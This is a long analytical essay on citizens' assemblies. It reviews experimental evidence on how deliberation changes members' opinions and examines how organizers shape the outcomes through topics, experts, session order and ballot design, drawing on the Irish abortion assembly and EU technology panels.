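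The organizers were of different kinds, but none was hostile to assisted dying. Macron wanted a law, Jersey's minister was responding to a petition for one, and the Nuffield Council had the links its critics complained about. A government firmly opposed to assisted dying would have little reason to convene an assembly on it, but the comparison would be more informative if one had done so and its assembly had reached the same conclusion.

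Organizers sometimes recruit people affected by the question instead of a cross-section of the public. All the members of a 2022 UK citizens' jury on editing human embryos had experience of genetic conditions, their own or in their families. A majority wanted the government to consider allowing embryo editing for serious conditions. People who live with such a condition know things that a random sample would have to learn from witnesses, and they also have more at stake. Their verdict is good evidence of what affected people think after studying the question but weak evidence of what the public would conclude, so it should not be added to the assisted-dying votes as another sample of the same population.

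### Verdicts against majority opinion

An assembly's verdict is harder to dismiss as a reflection of public opinion when it departs from that opinion. None of the three bodies on assisted dying did so on the main question. They may have done so on details, such as whether a tribunal should approve each case or whether a trusted person may speak for an unconscious patient, but few people have a settled opinion on these, so there is no clear public view to compare with the members' conclusions.

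The Irish vote for abortion on request is the clearest remaining example, but it is a single case, and Irish public opinion was already moving the same way.

That vote went in a liberal direction, as did the majorities on marriage and assisted dying. This could mean that people become more liberal when they study a moral question, that liberals are more willing to join, or that governments mostly refer questions on which a liberal change is already under discussion. A more informative case would be an assembly that began with a liberal majority and, after hearing the arguments, voted to keep or tighten a restriction. In France, opposition rose by four points, a small shift in that direction that came nowhere near changing the result.

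## Controlled studies of what changes members' minds

Surveys taken before and after an assembly, like those of the Irish members, measure only the combined effect of reading, hearing witnesses and talking with others. An assembly is supposed to judge arguments, so it matters which of these changed members' minds. Members persuaded by a briefing paper could have read it at home, and those who gave way to the rest of their table may not have judged the argument at all.

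News reports and the surveys themselves can also change people's answers. Someone who has just told an interviewer what she thinks about immigration may start reading about it, especially if she knows the interviewer will be back. To allow for this, researchers put the same questions at the same times to a control group who do not attend, and subtract the change among the controls from the change among the members. The result is the effect of attending, provided the two groups were alike at the start. Drawing lots among volunteers to decide who attends makes the groups alike except for chance differences. Where people choose whether to attend, the study is only a quasi-experiment, because whatever made them willing to attend may also have made them easier to persuade.

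A control group of this kind measures the effect of the whole event, and an information-only group shows how much of that effect comes from reading.

### The Irish pilot of 2011

In 2011, the year before the Irish government set up the Convention, a project called We the Citizens held a trial assembly with both kinds of comparison group. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) describes the experiment, which began with a telephone poll of about 1,200 adults. In the poll, 45 percent were interested in spending a weekend discussing some of the topics, but fewer than 30 percent were still interested once they heard the date. The team invited 160 of them and 100 came.

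Another 250 people were interested but could not attend for practical reasons, and agreed to receive briefing material on the economy only. The team interviewed 101 of them again after the assembly. It also interviewed 353 people twice without sending them anything, and a fresh sample of 500 people once, after the event. Because the people in the fresh sample had not answered the questions before, the team could use their answers to check whether the first interview had influenced the others. Their answers also gave no sign that outside events had caused a large shift in opinion.

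The members spent Saturday on political reform and Sunday morning on whether the government should close its budget deficit with higher taxes or lower spending. Two economists, one from a left-leaning think tank and the other from the employers' confederation, wrote the briefing and spoke to the members. The members then talked at tables of eight, each with a trained facilitator, and the economists stayed to answer questions.

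| Opinion | Assembly, before (%) | Assembly, after (%) | Information-only group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a property tax | 58 | 40 | No significant change | No significant change |
| For water charges | 62 | 85 | No change | 49% to 54% |
| Against selling state assets | 49 | 91 | 53% to 49% | 50% to 46% |
| For cutting spending | 66 | 74 | 61% to 66% | 63% to 68% |
| Against raising taxes | 64 | 49 | No significant change | No significant change |

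Opposition to selling state assets rose by 42 points among the members and fell slightly in the other two groups. Members' views on cutting spending moved by eight points, but the views of people who had stayed at home moved by five, so attending accounts for only about three.

These are net changes, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out. O'Malley and his colleagues therefore also measured how far people moved regardless of direction. By this measure, the members moved further than the information-only group on seven of eight questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, the sale of state assets and the return of student fees. The two economists had agreed with each other on both questions.

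That detail suggests another reading of the experiment. The information-only group received a paper, while the members heard its authors in person, questioned them and then talked at their tables. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of hearing the economists. Adding a group that listened to the economists and then went home would have made that possible. The researchers conclude that discussion matters more than information, but their data support only the claim that attending matters more than reading a paper. The published version, *Does talking matter?* (2020), still reports "a separate deliberation effect".

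There are other weaknesses:

- The groups differed from the start. On a seven-point scale of interest in politics, the members averaged 5.2, the information-only group 4.65 and the control group 4.2.
- Nobody checked whether the information-only group had read the paper.
- The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for change only in the expected direction and so halve the p-value. The members' growing sense that ordinary people have influence in politics had a p-value of 0.049. An ordinary test would have put it at about 0.10, which is not significant by the usual standard.
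- They chose topics on which the public was divided or undecided, since change was most likely there. The shifts are therefore probably larger than on a typical question.

The team also wanted to persuade the government to hold assemblies. Farrell, O'Malley and Suiter, in *Deliberative Democracy in Action Irish-Style*, call their findings "conclusive" and add that "deliberation works". These concerns are not enough to explain a 42-point shift, but they are a reason not to rely on the smaller shifts.

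*The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* uses the random selection of members for an assembly in Lisbon to avoid comparing unlike groups. It finds that two full days there raised people's political knowledge and their belief that the political system responds to people like them. These results concern politics in general, not opinions on the question before the assembly.

### Reading, listening and talking

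An Australian study appears to contradict the Irish one. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer questioned the 12 members of a citizens' jury on an environmental issue after they had received the evidence but before their formal discussion. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer think much of deliberation happens inside people's heads as they take in new information, which they call "deliberation within".

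Twelve people is a very small sample, and the order of events favours the study's conclusion. The jurors received information first, so those who were easiest to move had probably already changed their minds before the discussion began. A Danish Deliberative Poll on joining the euro had a similar result. According to O'Malley and colleagues, opinions changed more between the recruitment interview and a second interview three weeks later, when people had received their briefing materials, than over the weekend itself. That study had no control group, so the change may have come from the national debate about the euro. The researchers had also changed how they asked the questions.

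The Irish and Australian findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the researchers separated information from discussion differently. In the Australian jury, the information phase included all the evidence presented to the jurors. In the Irish pilot, "information" meant a paper sent to participants' homes, and hearing the economists counted as part of deliberation. Both results would follow if people change their minds mostly when they listen to witnesses in person, and less when they read or talk among themselves. This is a guess, since neither study measured the effect of witnesses separately.

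The evidence that reading alone does little is somewhat better. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier experiments that split a Deliberative Poll into its parts. People who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. The Danish result suggests otherwise, but that study is weaker because it had no controls.

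If members change their minds mainly because of the witnesses' evidence, organizers could let them hear it and vote without any discussion, and 99 votes would then be something like 99 separate judgements. If the change comes mainly from discussion, the votes are no longer separate, but members may have found flaws in the arguments together that none of them would have seen alone.

Researchers have begun to study what changes members' minds inside the small groups. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, developed a statistical method to measure how far group members persuade one another and applied it to a large randomized experiment. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses a language model to label every statement in a deliberation by the position it supports, how well the speaker justifies it and whether it adds anything new, then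 compares these labels with the shift in opinion in each group. This could help distinguish groups that changed their views after hearing new reasons from groups that did so after hearing the same view repeated.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters met in Dallas for a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room and spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same questions but received no briefing papers and took part in no discussions. As in other Deliberative Polls, participants recorded their opinions only in confidential questionnaires, so they had less reason to follow the majority than members of an assembly that votes publicly and announces each result.

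Fishkin and colleagues focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. On 20 of them, the parties either converged significantly more than they did in the control group or ended up on the same side. Some shifts were very large. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 percent.

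The people with the strongest views moved most, and on all 26 proposals those who started at the ends of the scale moved towards the middle. Some of that would have happened anyway, because a person who answers 10 out of 10 can only stay there or come down. But this also applied to the controls with the strongest views, and the participants still moved significantly more than those controls on every proposal.

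However, the controls were less educated than the participants, and their opinions were about a third of a point more conservative on a scale from 0 to 10, according to figures in a follow-up study, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues' *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024). This gap is small, but it is in the same direction as the one between the Irish members and the public. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of information from that of discussion, since the controls had neither.

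### Which way opinions move

America in One Room covered many subjects, which makes it a useful test of whether deliberation itself makes people more liberal. The follow-up study combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Subject | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
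| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The participants moved to the left on four subjects and to the right on the economy. Fishkin and his colleagues conclude that deliberation can move people either way, depending on the issues. Their evidence that it doesn't always make people more liberal comes only from the economic questions. Democrats who stopped supporting expensive proposals had worried about the national debt and a national minimum wage that ignored local differences. On immigration, which is closer to the moral questions put to assemblies, Republicans moved a long way towards Democrats, while Democrats became still more liberal.

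One explanation is that people change their minds when they meet considerations that are new to them. Some participants had friends or relatives without legal status, and their experience became part of the discussion. Many Democrats may never have looked closely at what their own side's plans would cost. Another explanation is that the briefing papers or the experts leaned one way on some subjects. An advisory committee with a range of views had checked the papers for balance, but the researchers cannot rule out such a bias without running the same event with different materials, as experiments on framing do.

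### Whether like-minded groups grow more extreme

Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization" predicts that people who already lean one way will lean further that way after talking to one another. He gives two main reasons. In a group that mostly agrees, members hear many arguments for the common view and few against it. They also compare themselves with the others and adjust their opinions to fit in. Sunstein expects a group split evenly between two open-minded camps to move towards the middle.

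Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä tested this prediction in the Finnish city of Turku in the spring of 2012 and described the experiment in a conference paper, *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (2013). They sent 12,000 adults a questionnaire with 14 questions about immigration and combined the answers into a score from 0 (against) to 14 (in favour). They left out people near the middle, then randomly assigned volunteers either to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four people from each side. In total, 207 people took part. Each group had a moderator, rules about respect and giving reasons, and a short factual briefing, and talked for about four hours.

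The 369 controls only filled in questionnaires. Their answers also changed, as opponents of immigration became 0.50 points more favourable and supporters became 0.51 points less favourable. The last column of the table shows the participants' change minus the controls' change.

| Group | People | Before | After | Change | Change minus controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents among themselves | 42 | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
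| Opponents in mixed groups | 44 | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.30 |
| Supporters among themselves | 77 | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | 44 | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |

Grönlund, Herne and Setälä's *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?* (2015) reports as its main finding that people with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when they talked only to each other. However, controls who shared their views became almost as tolerant without talking to anybody, and the discussion groups' additional gain of 0.17 points could easily be chance.

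Controls who opposed immigration and controls who supported it drifted towards the middle by the same amount. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires had made them think about the issue. A simpler possible cause is that the researchers sorted people by the same answers that they later used as the starting point. Anyone who happened to answer more harshly than usual that day was more likely to be classed as an opponent, and would probably give a milder answer next time. The reverse would happen among supporters.

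After this adjustment, the experiment contradicts Sunstein less than it first appears to. Opponents of immigration did not grow more extreme in like-minded groups, which counts against him. But supporters in like-minded groups did, by 0.80 points compared with the controls, a difference too large to put down to chance. The strongest effect was in the mixed groups, where opponents moved towards the supporters and the supporters hardly moved, whereas Sunstein would have expected both sides to move.

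Self-selection was also a problem in this experiment. The researchers invited 183 people from each side, but only 121 supporters and 86 opponents came. The opponents who stayed away were significantly more hostile to immigration than those who came, so the experiment provides the least evidence about the people who would have been hardest to persuade.

The Finnish results bear on the 2016–18 Assembly because most of its members who took a side on abortion already wanted change when researchers first asked them. Their tables must often have resembled the groups of Finnish supporters more than the mixed groups, and support for change among members kept rising until the end. Members were unlikely to hear only one side, because the Assembly balanced its campaign speakers and provided moderators and fact-based briefings. But the Finnish supporters also had moderators and fact-based briefings,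 and they still moved further in the direction they already favoured.

Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found no differences in social background, thinking style or emotional make-up between Finnish participants who became more extreme and those who became more moderate. They also question the usual assumption that moderation is the better outcome. If one side is right, people who move from that side towards the middle move away from the truth.

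### How long the changes last

Three weeks after the Finnish event, none of the four groups had moved back significantly towards its earlier views, and the opponents who had talked among themselves had become still more favourable to immigration. By then, 34 of the 86 opponents had moved to the supporters' half of the scale, while none of the 121 supporters had moved to the opponents' half.

In the American study, about two-thirds of the leftward shift in the overall score had reversed by July 2020, ten months later, and the shift on the economy had almost vanished. Compared with the controls, participants showed no clear long-term change in their policy opinions. They had gone home to their usual news and a bitter presidential campaign. The Irish members' opinions also tended to slip back between weekends, though some of that came from changes in who was answering.

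Voting intentions are an exception. In October 2020, 60 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 45 percent of the controls. Fishkin and his colleagues argue that the weekend made participants more interested in politics, so they followed the campaign more closely and voted more in line with their policy views. Part of the gap may come from participants having been more liberal than the controls to begin with. The researchers tried to allow for this by predicting each participant's vote from their earlier views, and found that moderately liberal participants were more likely to choose Biden than predicted. The shift in policy opinions during the weekend accounts for only about two points of the 15-point gap.

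In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, Van der Does and Jacquet systematically reviewed research on the lasting effects of mini-publics on participants and the effects on people who did not take part. They concluded that the evidence for most of these effects is tentative.

Fishkin and his colleagues do not think it matters that changes of opinion fade when the purpose is to advise a government. They want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and they count the later return to old opinions as forgetting. That is reasonable if members understood something on Sunday that they no longer remembered by July. But members would also return to their old opinions if the mood of the weekend had swayed them and they reconsidered at home. Asking members to restate the arguments ten months later would help distinguish forgetting from reconsidering.

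### Changed opinions and better ones

O'Malley and colleagues point out that people could change their minds in the wrong direction, yet researchers on deliberation often treat change as a sign of success. Factual beliefs can be checked. In the Finnish experiment, the average score on ten questions about immigration rose from 43 to 63 percent, and the four groups gained almost equally. But people who learned more did not change their opinions more, so learning the facts does not seem to have changed their minds. Opponents of immigration moved further if their group included an immigrant. Perhaps they learned something about immigrants' lives that a quiz does not cover, or found it awkward to argue against immigration in front of an immigrant.

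Grönlund and colleagues regard the increase in tolerance as a good sign because they think deliberation should weed out opinions that rest on prejudice and let general moral principles prevail. But someone who opposes immigration for reasons other than prejudice would not accept the increase as evidence that the discussion had improved anything. It is circular to judge deliberation good because it produced a liberal result and then cite its quality as evidence that the result is right.

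Another approach is to judge members' reasoning rather than their conclusions. *Deliberative Reason and the Effect of Minipublic Configurations* (2025), a meta-analysis of 22 mini-publics, finds that participants' reasoning improved where, among other conditions, organizers began with activities that helped the group get to know one another. Such a measure can show that members are thinking more carefully than when they arrived, but people who think carefully can still disagree about moral questions such as abortion.

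Few of these experiments dealt with moral questions. The Irish pilot was about taxes, the Australian jury about the environment and the Danish poll about a currency. Immigration raises moral questions, but also factual ones about jobs and public spending. *Deliberation and Polarization*, a laboratory experiment with 216 people, tests a moral question more directly. Its participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization, in like-minded or mixed groups that decided either unanimously or by taking the median proposal. Discussion consistently moved their decisions towards the researchers' benchmarks of fairness, even in like-minded groups. But people may have been reluctant to look selfish in front of others, and the benchmarks rest on a moral judgement. Somebody who thinks we owe refugees much more than an equal share, or nothing, would not see a move towards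 the benchmarks as an improvement.

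## How organizers shape what an assembly decides

The Irish pilot, the Finnish experiment and America in One Room all compared people who attended an event with people who did not, so none can show what the same people would have concluded after a different programme. Assembly members rarely design the programme. The organizers (the sponsoring government, the chair, the secretariat and the expert advisory group) choose the topic, word the question, decide which kinds of expert to invite, order the sessions, draft the ballot and write the report. An organizer could sway the result at any of these points, either through bias or by taking something for granted in good faith.

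### The topic and the question

Irish governments picked topics largely to solve their own problems. According to Farrell and colleagues, the 2016–18 Assembly's list came from Fine Gael's election manifesto, international pressure over abortion and climate change, and bargaining with the independents whose votes the party needed. Katherine Zappone, one of those independents, made abortion a condition of joining the government. Other independents feared the prime minister would call a snap election, which is probably why fixed-term parliaments made the list. Two topics from the manifesto, reform of the upper house and the powers of parliamentary inquiries, were dropped.

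The organizers then spent nine and a half days on abortion, four on climate change and one on fixed-term parliaments. Farrell and colleagues think climate change clearly needed more time, and attribute the difference partly to the budget and politicians' priorities.

A government that chooses an assembly's topic can keep a question from members altogether, though it does not control how they vote. Suiter (2018), in *Embedding Deliberation in the Political Process*, defends the Irish bodies but names this control over topics as their main problem. The Convention partly remedied it by letting members choose two extra topics at the end. They chose parliamentary reform and economic, social and cultural rights, and the government rejected their proposals on those rights.

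The Irish parliament left the abortion question open, telling the Assembly to consider the Eighth Amendment and make whatever recommendations it saw fit. In 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked 150 EU citizens the narrower question of what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", meaning simulated online spaces that people enter through an avatar. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, point out that this wording excluded the question of whether anyone should develop virtual worlds.

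### The experts and the order of sessions

The 2016–18 Assembly approached abortion chiefly through law and medicine. Its chair, Mary Laffoy, was a former Supreme Court judge, three of the five advisers whom Suiter names were lawyers, and many of the table moderators had legal training. Carolan argues in *Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Abortion as a Model for Democratic Change?* (2018) that no such design is neutral, because someone has to decide how to frame an issue, which disciplines to approach it from and what counts as evidence, and each decision favours some kinds of contribution over others. He thinks Laffoy's familiarity with court procedure led her to favour formal legal methods, which left the agenda open to the charge of legalism.

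Ireland's Citizens' Assembly heard six women's stories as anonymous recordings. In *Abortion and the Citizens' Assembly*, Máiréad Enright (2018), a law lecturer who campaigned to repeal Ireland's constitutional restriction on abortion, objects that the Assembly invited no woman to speak in person as an expert on her own abortion. She thinks this reduced the women's experience to evidence for members to evaluate. Anonymity may have allowed some of the six to take part, but it also meant that members could not question them as they could the lawyers and doctors.

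Laffoy deliberately began with the facts. She told members in April 2017 that this was why they had not given each side equal time, the more familiar approach, except on the day set aside for campaigners, according to the Citizens' Assembly's transcript. Members had spent three weekends on the clause and its effects on patients by the time 17 groups argued about abortion in March. If the assembly had opened with the moral status of the foetus, members might have listened to the same medical evidence differently. Nobody has run the Irish programme in another order, so the size of this effect is unknown.

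Members did have some say in the programme. A steering group of members agreed it with the advisers. In September 2017 the full membership agreed to swap the last two topics so that they would finish discussing how Ireland runs referendums before an abortion campaign began, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Final Report on Manner in which Referenda are Held*.

### The abortion ballots

Laffoy and the advisory group prepared the draft ballots from members' suggestions, and the members' steering group met her about them twice.

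Because of the order of the ballots, a member who wanted only one narrow exception to the clause had to vote on Ballot 1 with those who wanted to remove the clause entirely. The 87 percent who rejected the clause therefore agreed only that it should change.

The order of the votes may also have decided the choice between deletion and replacement. The ballot was secret, so all 12 members who had voted to keep the clause could then have chosen replacement. If they did, a single ballot with three options would have put deletion first by one vote. Both methods are honest, and many electoral experts would prefer two steps because the winner needs a majority. But the organizers had to choose a method before anyone knew how members would vote.

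The order of the votes made less difference to the question that surprised people most, whether to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. That question was included in a table of reasons and time limits, and Sharon Finegan, the Assembly's secretary, explained that members would reach the same table whether they voted for deletion or for giving parliament the power to legislate.

The organizers' second influence was Laffoy's explanation before each vote. In *Explanation of Wording on Draft Ballot 2*, Laffoy (2017) reviewed the barrister Brian Murray's advice and concluded that the implications of simple repeal "would be uncertain". She added that either option could lead to a more liberal law or a stricter one. But she called only deletion uncertain, although judges would have had to interpret a replacement text too. Members had a fresh copy of Murray's paper in their packs that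 morning. If six of the 50 members who voted for replacement had switched to deletion, it would have won.

The third influence was the list of options. The University Times' *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access* (2017) reports that members asked for so many changes to the draft table of reasons and time limits that the vote started late. They added socio-economic reasons, which most of them then accepted as grounds for abortion in some circumstances. The final ballot paper also dropped the phrase "available on request" and kept the drier "no restriction as to reasons". But the time limits stayed the same as in Laffoy's *Explanation of Wording on Draft Ballot 4B* (2017), so members who favoured a 16-week limit could not vote for it.

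Enright's main complaint is that that table treats abortion as something the law forbids except for listed reasons and up to set stages of pregnancy. Members never compared this with a law that regulates abortion like any other medical procedure. Questions about where a woman could get an abortion, and from whom, were left to the "ancillary recommendations", and Enright notes that access became the main legal dispute once parliament began to legislate.

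The votes give her limited support. Only four of the 81 members with an opinion chose no restriction as to reasons and no time limit, a combination close to her preferred model. But nobody had made the case for it to them, and the neighbouring columns made it look like the extreme choice.

Organizers have little room for judgement once members have marked their ballot papers, but they had more with the ancillary recommendations. Members filled in a response form, and Laffoy said her report would include any "emerging consensus, themes or issues". TheJournal.ie's *Citizens' Assembly publishes additional recommendations on the Eighth Amendment* (2017) reports that this produced five recommendations. Somebody had to read the forms and decide which comments amounted to a theme, and members did not vote on those decisions.

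### Complaints from both camps

Carolan noticed that people's opinions of the process tended to depend on its results. Groups that wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment dismissed the Assembly as unrepresentative and illegitimate after it recommended reform. The Pro Life Campaign called it a "farce" and wanted parliament to investigate how it had become a "campaigning body", according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*.

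But for a few hours after Ballot 2, supporters of repeal believed that the Assembly might recommend against reform, and some of them made similar complaints. On Twitter, they and some members alleged lobbying inside the Assembly, questioned whether members understood the issue, and complained that the Assembly had the wrong experts and that Murray's paper had too much influence. At the end of that day Laffoy asked members to be collegial again. The next afternoon members voted far more liberally, and when the report came out the Coalition to Repeal the Eighth Amendment welcomed it as the view of a cross-section of the electorate.

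Carolan concludes that the Assembly's reputation may rest more on its outcome than on its process, though he admits that Twitter comments are weak evidence. Some criticism, though, came before any vote. The Abortion Rights Campaign's *analysis of Saturday 7 January session of the Citizens' Assembly* described the Assembly as a delaying tactic and complained that its terms of reference were hard to establish. Just before the April weekend, Enright, in *Repealing the Eighth strikes balance between constitutional principles and practicable laws*, objected that technical constitutional arguments crowd out everything else whenever abortion comes up. A self-interested complaint can also be correct. People who disliked the vote for replacement had a reason to look hard at how the organizers had presented the choice, and they found a problem with it.

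Most of these essays appeared in a 2018 symposium on a constitutional law blog. Its editors, Arban and Daly (2018), report in *The Citizens' Assembly in Ireland* that despite significant efforts they could not recruit any lawyer strongly opposed to the Assembly's outcome. As a result, lawyers who thought the process too cautious have published fuller objections than those who thought it too liberal.

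Suiter defends the process by pointing to safeguards the organizers built in. None of the advisers on abortion had taken a public position on the constitutional restrictions, and they chose the witnesses together with a group of members. The seating changed every weekend so that nobody got used to one set of companions. After each weekend, Suiter and Farrell surveyed members on the quality of the discussion and reported to the secretariat. Most members said they had enough chance to speak and that others respected their views, though they were less sure that nobody had dominated.

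These surveys are good evidence of how people behaved in the table discussions. They cannot show whether the agenda was slanted, because members who never heard about an option have no reason to miss it. Neutral advisers can also overlook a slant. Involve, a British charity that runs participation exercises, responds to the charge that agendas are rigged by saying that an advisory group includes experts from all sides of the debate. The Irish group was instead made up of people who had not publicly taken sides. A campaigner on the panel would have been quick to spot an assumption that hurt her cause, but three neutral lawyers might all find it natural to treat abortion as a legal problem.

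David Kenny, a constitutional lawyer who addressed the Assembly, offers a more qualified defence in *Repeal or Replace?* (2018). He thinks Murray's advice was sound, since the risk from deletion was real but small. He also accepts that a single uncontradicted legal opinion was bound to persuade members. But whether to run a small legal risk is a political judgement, and a lawyer has no special authority on it. Politicians later disagreed about it. The parliamentary committee thought deletion certain enough, while the Attorney General, the government's legal adviser, shared the Assembly's caution and supported a short clause confirming parliament's power.

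Kenny doubts that the obvious remedies would have worked. He thinks that having lawyers argue opposing sides would probably have confused people, and that excluding legal questions would have left them to the government, which in Ireland often cites unpublished legal advice as a reason for doing nothing. Carolan credits the organizers with being far more open than those of the Convention, whose agenda and use of experts he had called opaque and apparently ad hoc in a 2015 article (abstract in Equality by Lot's *Carolan*). He also reads the vote for replacement as a sign that members understood the legal problem.

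The criticism of Ballot 2 therefore holds only in a modest form. Members gave a reasonable answer to the question as the organizers presented it, but they might have answered differently if they had heard a lawyer say that the risk was too small to matter. The margin was narrow enough that such testimony could have changed the result.

### Politicians as members

A third of the Convention's members were politicians, so people with political interests could influence the other members from within. Farrell and colleagues looked for signs of this influence in three places.

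Farrell and colleagues first checked who talked. Note-takers at the tables ticked a sheet each time someone spoke, and counted 560 contributions by citizens and 356 by politicians. The article presents these as 61 and 39 percent "on a per capita basis", but they are shares of the total. With 66 citizens and 33 politicians, politicians spoke about 27 percent more often per person than citizens. The article describes this as slightly more, which is fair, although a tick could stand for a nod of agreement or a speech.

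In the public sessions, politicians were usually first to the microphone. Citizens agreed that some participants dominated the discussion in only 14 percent of their survey answers, and politicians in 9 percent of theirs. The highest figure for all members was 20 percent, for the weekend on parliamentary reform. A few citizens told interviewers that politicians sometimes used subtler methods, such as guiding the note-taker's summary of the discussion.

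Including politicians worked less well in a British trial in 2015. Its organizers ran one assembly of citizens only and another that included politicians, and members of the mixed assembly were more likely to feel that some people dominated, usually the politicians. The trial lasted only two weekends, while the Convention ran for 14 months, which Farrell and colleagues suggest gave its members time to get used to one another.

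They next used a survey of candidates at the 2011 election to compare the politicians' opinions with those of their colleagues. On a scale where higher scores are more conservative, 13 politicians who joined the Convention averaged 4.23 and 69 elected colleagues who did not join averaged 5.03. With so few people, the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.25). There is slightly stronger evidence that the politicians who attended were more liberal than those who stayed away (p = 0.058). The parties chose their own representatives, and liberals may have been keener to volunteer.

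The clearest sign of influence came in the discussion of the electoral system, which determines whether politicians keep their seats. Beforehand, four of the seven politicians who answered a survey opposed changing it, compared with seven of 24 citizens. Farrell and colleagues say that opinion then shifted from supporting reform to opposing it, but in their figures support fell only from 20 to 17 of the 31 people who answered both surveys.

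A net shift of three people is weak evidence. The politicians may also simply have had good arguments, since they know from experience how an electoral system works. Doyle and Walsh note that Irish voters rejected attempts to replace the system in 1959 and 1968. Still, this is the only topic on which the politicians were more reluctant than the citizens at the start and opinion then moved toward the politicians' view. Farrell and colleagues recommend that any future mixed body choose its politicians by lot and avoid topics in which the politicians have a personal stake.

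### Panels for the European Union and co-construction in France

Petit and Oleart describe much heavier steering. They attended every session of the Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds and of a 2024 panel of 60 Belgians on artificial intelligence, which Belgium's foreign ministry held while the country chaired the Council of the EU. The consultancy Missions Publiques helped run both panels. It had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose virtual worlds as the topic.

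On the first weekend of the virtual worlds panel, members made magazine collages of good and bad futures, before they knew much about the technology. The organizers built the rest of the work on these visions. On the last day of that weekend, a committee of experts answered members' questions, and an improvised theatre group gave comic answers alongside them. The experts came mainly from the Commission's staff, followed by academics and then company representatives and consultants. During the second session, the organizers showed a promotional video by the carmaker Renault about its use of virtual worlds and offered no critical view. In the final session, a member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse, the industry's name for a connected set of such worlds.

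Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies. More than a quarter dealt with research, innovation and the labour market. Petit and Oleart call the exercise "citizenwashing", by which they mean using selected citizens to make an existing policy look like the public's choice.

The Belgian organizers thought members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they picked different experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. Petit and Oleart, however, had heard no expert attack AI outright. More than 40 experts took part, but none came from trade unions or from groups that campaign on data rights. When one member asked why nobody had mentioned Israel's military use of AI, a moderator cut in and called on someone else.

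The final texts mentioned worries about risk 14 times, yet their proposals concentrated on European competitiveness, private investment and low taxes. This fits the charge that the organizers steered members, but Petit and Oleart cannot show that the design caused the conclusions. Nobody surveyed members beforehand or ran a second panel with other experts, and many Europeans may favour investment in technology anyway. The two researchers could follow only the French-speaking tables of the Belgian panel, and they openly criticize technology companies' influence on EU policy. Their strongest evidence is that the organizers changed the experts and said they did so to make members less negative.

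France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which began in 2019, made its organizers' involvement part of the method. Its 150 members were to draw up measures against climate change through "co-construction" with outside specialists. Experts helped members develop their ideas, and lawyers turned many of them into legal text. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the sessions, concluded in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022) that this input was substantial but did not take away members' creativity or freedom of choice. It helped members agree, but their proposals won little support from the wider public.

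Co-construction suits an assembly that has to write a workable policy better than one that reviews arguments. Anyone using a review to learn whether ordinary people find an argument convincing has to be able to separate the members' judgement from that of the people who helped them write it down.

### What conversation does to framing

Framing influences judgement through how a question or argument is presented, apart from its content. Supporters of mini-publics often say that discussion protects members from framing. For example, Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren proposed in a 2014 book chapter that mini-publics might overcome framing effects.

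James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested the idea in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). They gave people an article about a plan to limit the money in American election campaigns. One version presented the limits as a threat to free speech, and the other as a way to curb special interests. People who read the second version supported the plan more, which is the ordinary framing effect. Some participants then talked about the plan in small groups. The gap remained when everyone in a group had read the same version, but it disappeared when groups mixed readers of both.

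This supports the claim about mini-publics only if people with rival frames talk to each other. Random selection does not guarantee that, because members of different ages and classes still hear the same speakers and read the same briefing papers. If the organizers present only one frame, an assembly resembles Druckman and Nelson's unmixed groups, unless members bring other frames themselves.

Most members of Ireland's 2016–18 Citizens' Assembly already had views on abortion, which the country had been arguing about for more than three decades. The organizers invited pro-life and pro-choice speakers, and members insisted on adding the pregnant woman's rights to Ballot 3. Few people have settled ideas about virtual worlds, so the European Commission's panel on that subject had little to set against the Commission's framing. Most of the Irish members were in a similar position on one legal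 question. Hardly any could have had a view on what judges would do if voters deleted the constitution's abortion clause, and all of them heard the same account of it. TheJournal.ie reports that they discussed the draft of Ballot 2 at their tables and left its wording unchanged.

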